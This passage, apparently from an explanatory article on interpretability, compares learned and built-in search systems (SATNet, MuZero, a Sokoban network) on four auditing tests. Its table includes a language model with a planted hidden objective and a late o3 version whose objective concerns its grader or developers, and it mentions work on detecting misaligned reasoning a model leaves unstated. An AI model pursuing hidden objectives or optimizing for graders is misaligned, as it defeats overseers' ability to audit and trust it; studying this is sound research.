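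The number of parts is also a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each fragment of text to predict almost as well as it does with all of them. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose whole networks and now concentrates on nearer-term safety work, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words.

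### Learned and built-in search on the four tests

The table sets these results beside the systems with built-in optimizers described earlier.

| System | Locatable | Readable | Binding | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATNet, 4×4 Sudoku | yes | yes, once decoded | yes, with an exact solver | yes, for this puzzle |
| Latent planners | yes | partly, after mapping the cost in a simulator | not always, since long searches can find overrated plans | not tested |
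| MuZero | yes | the scores, but not the reasons for them | mostly, though the policy limits the search | no |
| Sokoban network | the plan, not an objective | the plan | the plan, in most tests | no |
| Language model with a planted objective | no, only a related feature | yes, for teams with the training data | yes, even for quirks left out of training | no |
| Late version of o3 | no | on one question, grader or developers | on the tested tasks | no |

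Built-in optimizers have a clear lead only on the first test. It took several studies to find the plan in the Sokoban network, while anyone with the code can find a planner's cost function. The lead in readability depends heavily on SATNet's smallest puzzles. Comparing SATNet's layer with a language model of 70 billion parameters mostly shows differences in size and task.

Sokoban allows a fairer comparison because MuZero plays it too, although not as well as networks of the kind Bush and colleagues studied, according to their paper. MuZero's search tree makes it easier to see which moves the system compared. The learned planner has no such tree, but its plan is laid out on the squares of the board, which makes it easier to see where the boxes will go. An auditor can't read off from either system why one position is better than another.
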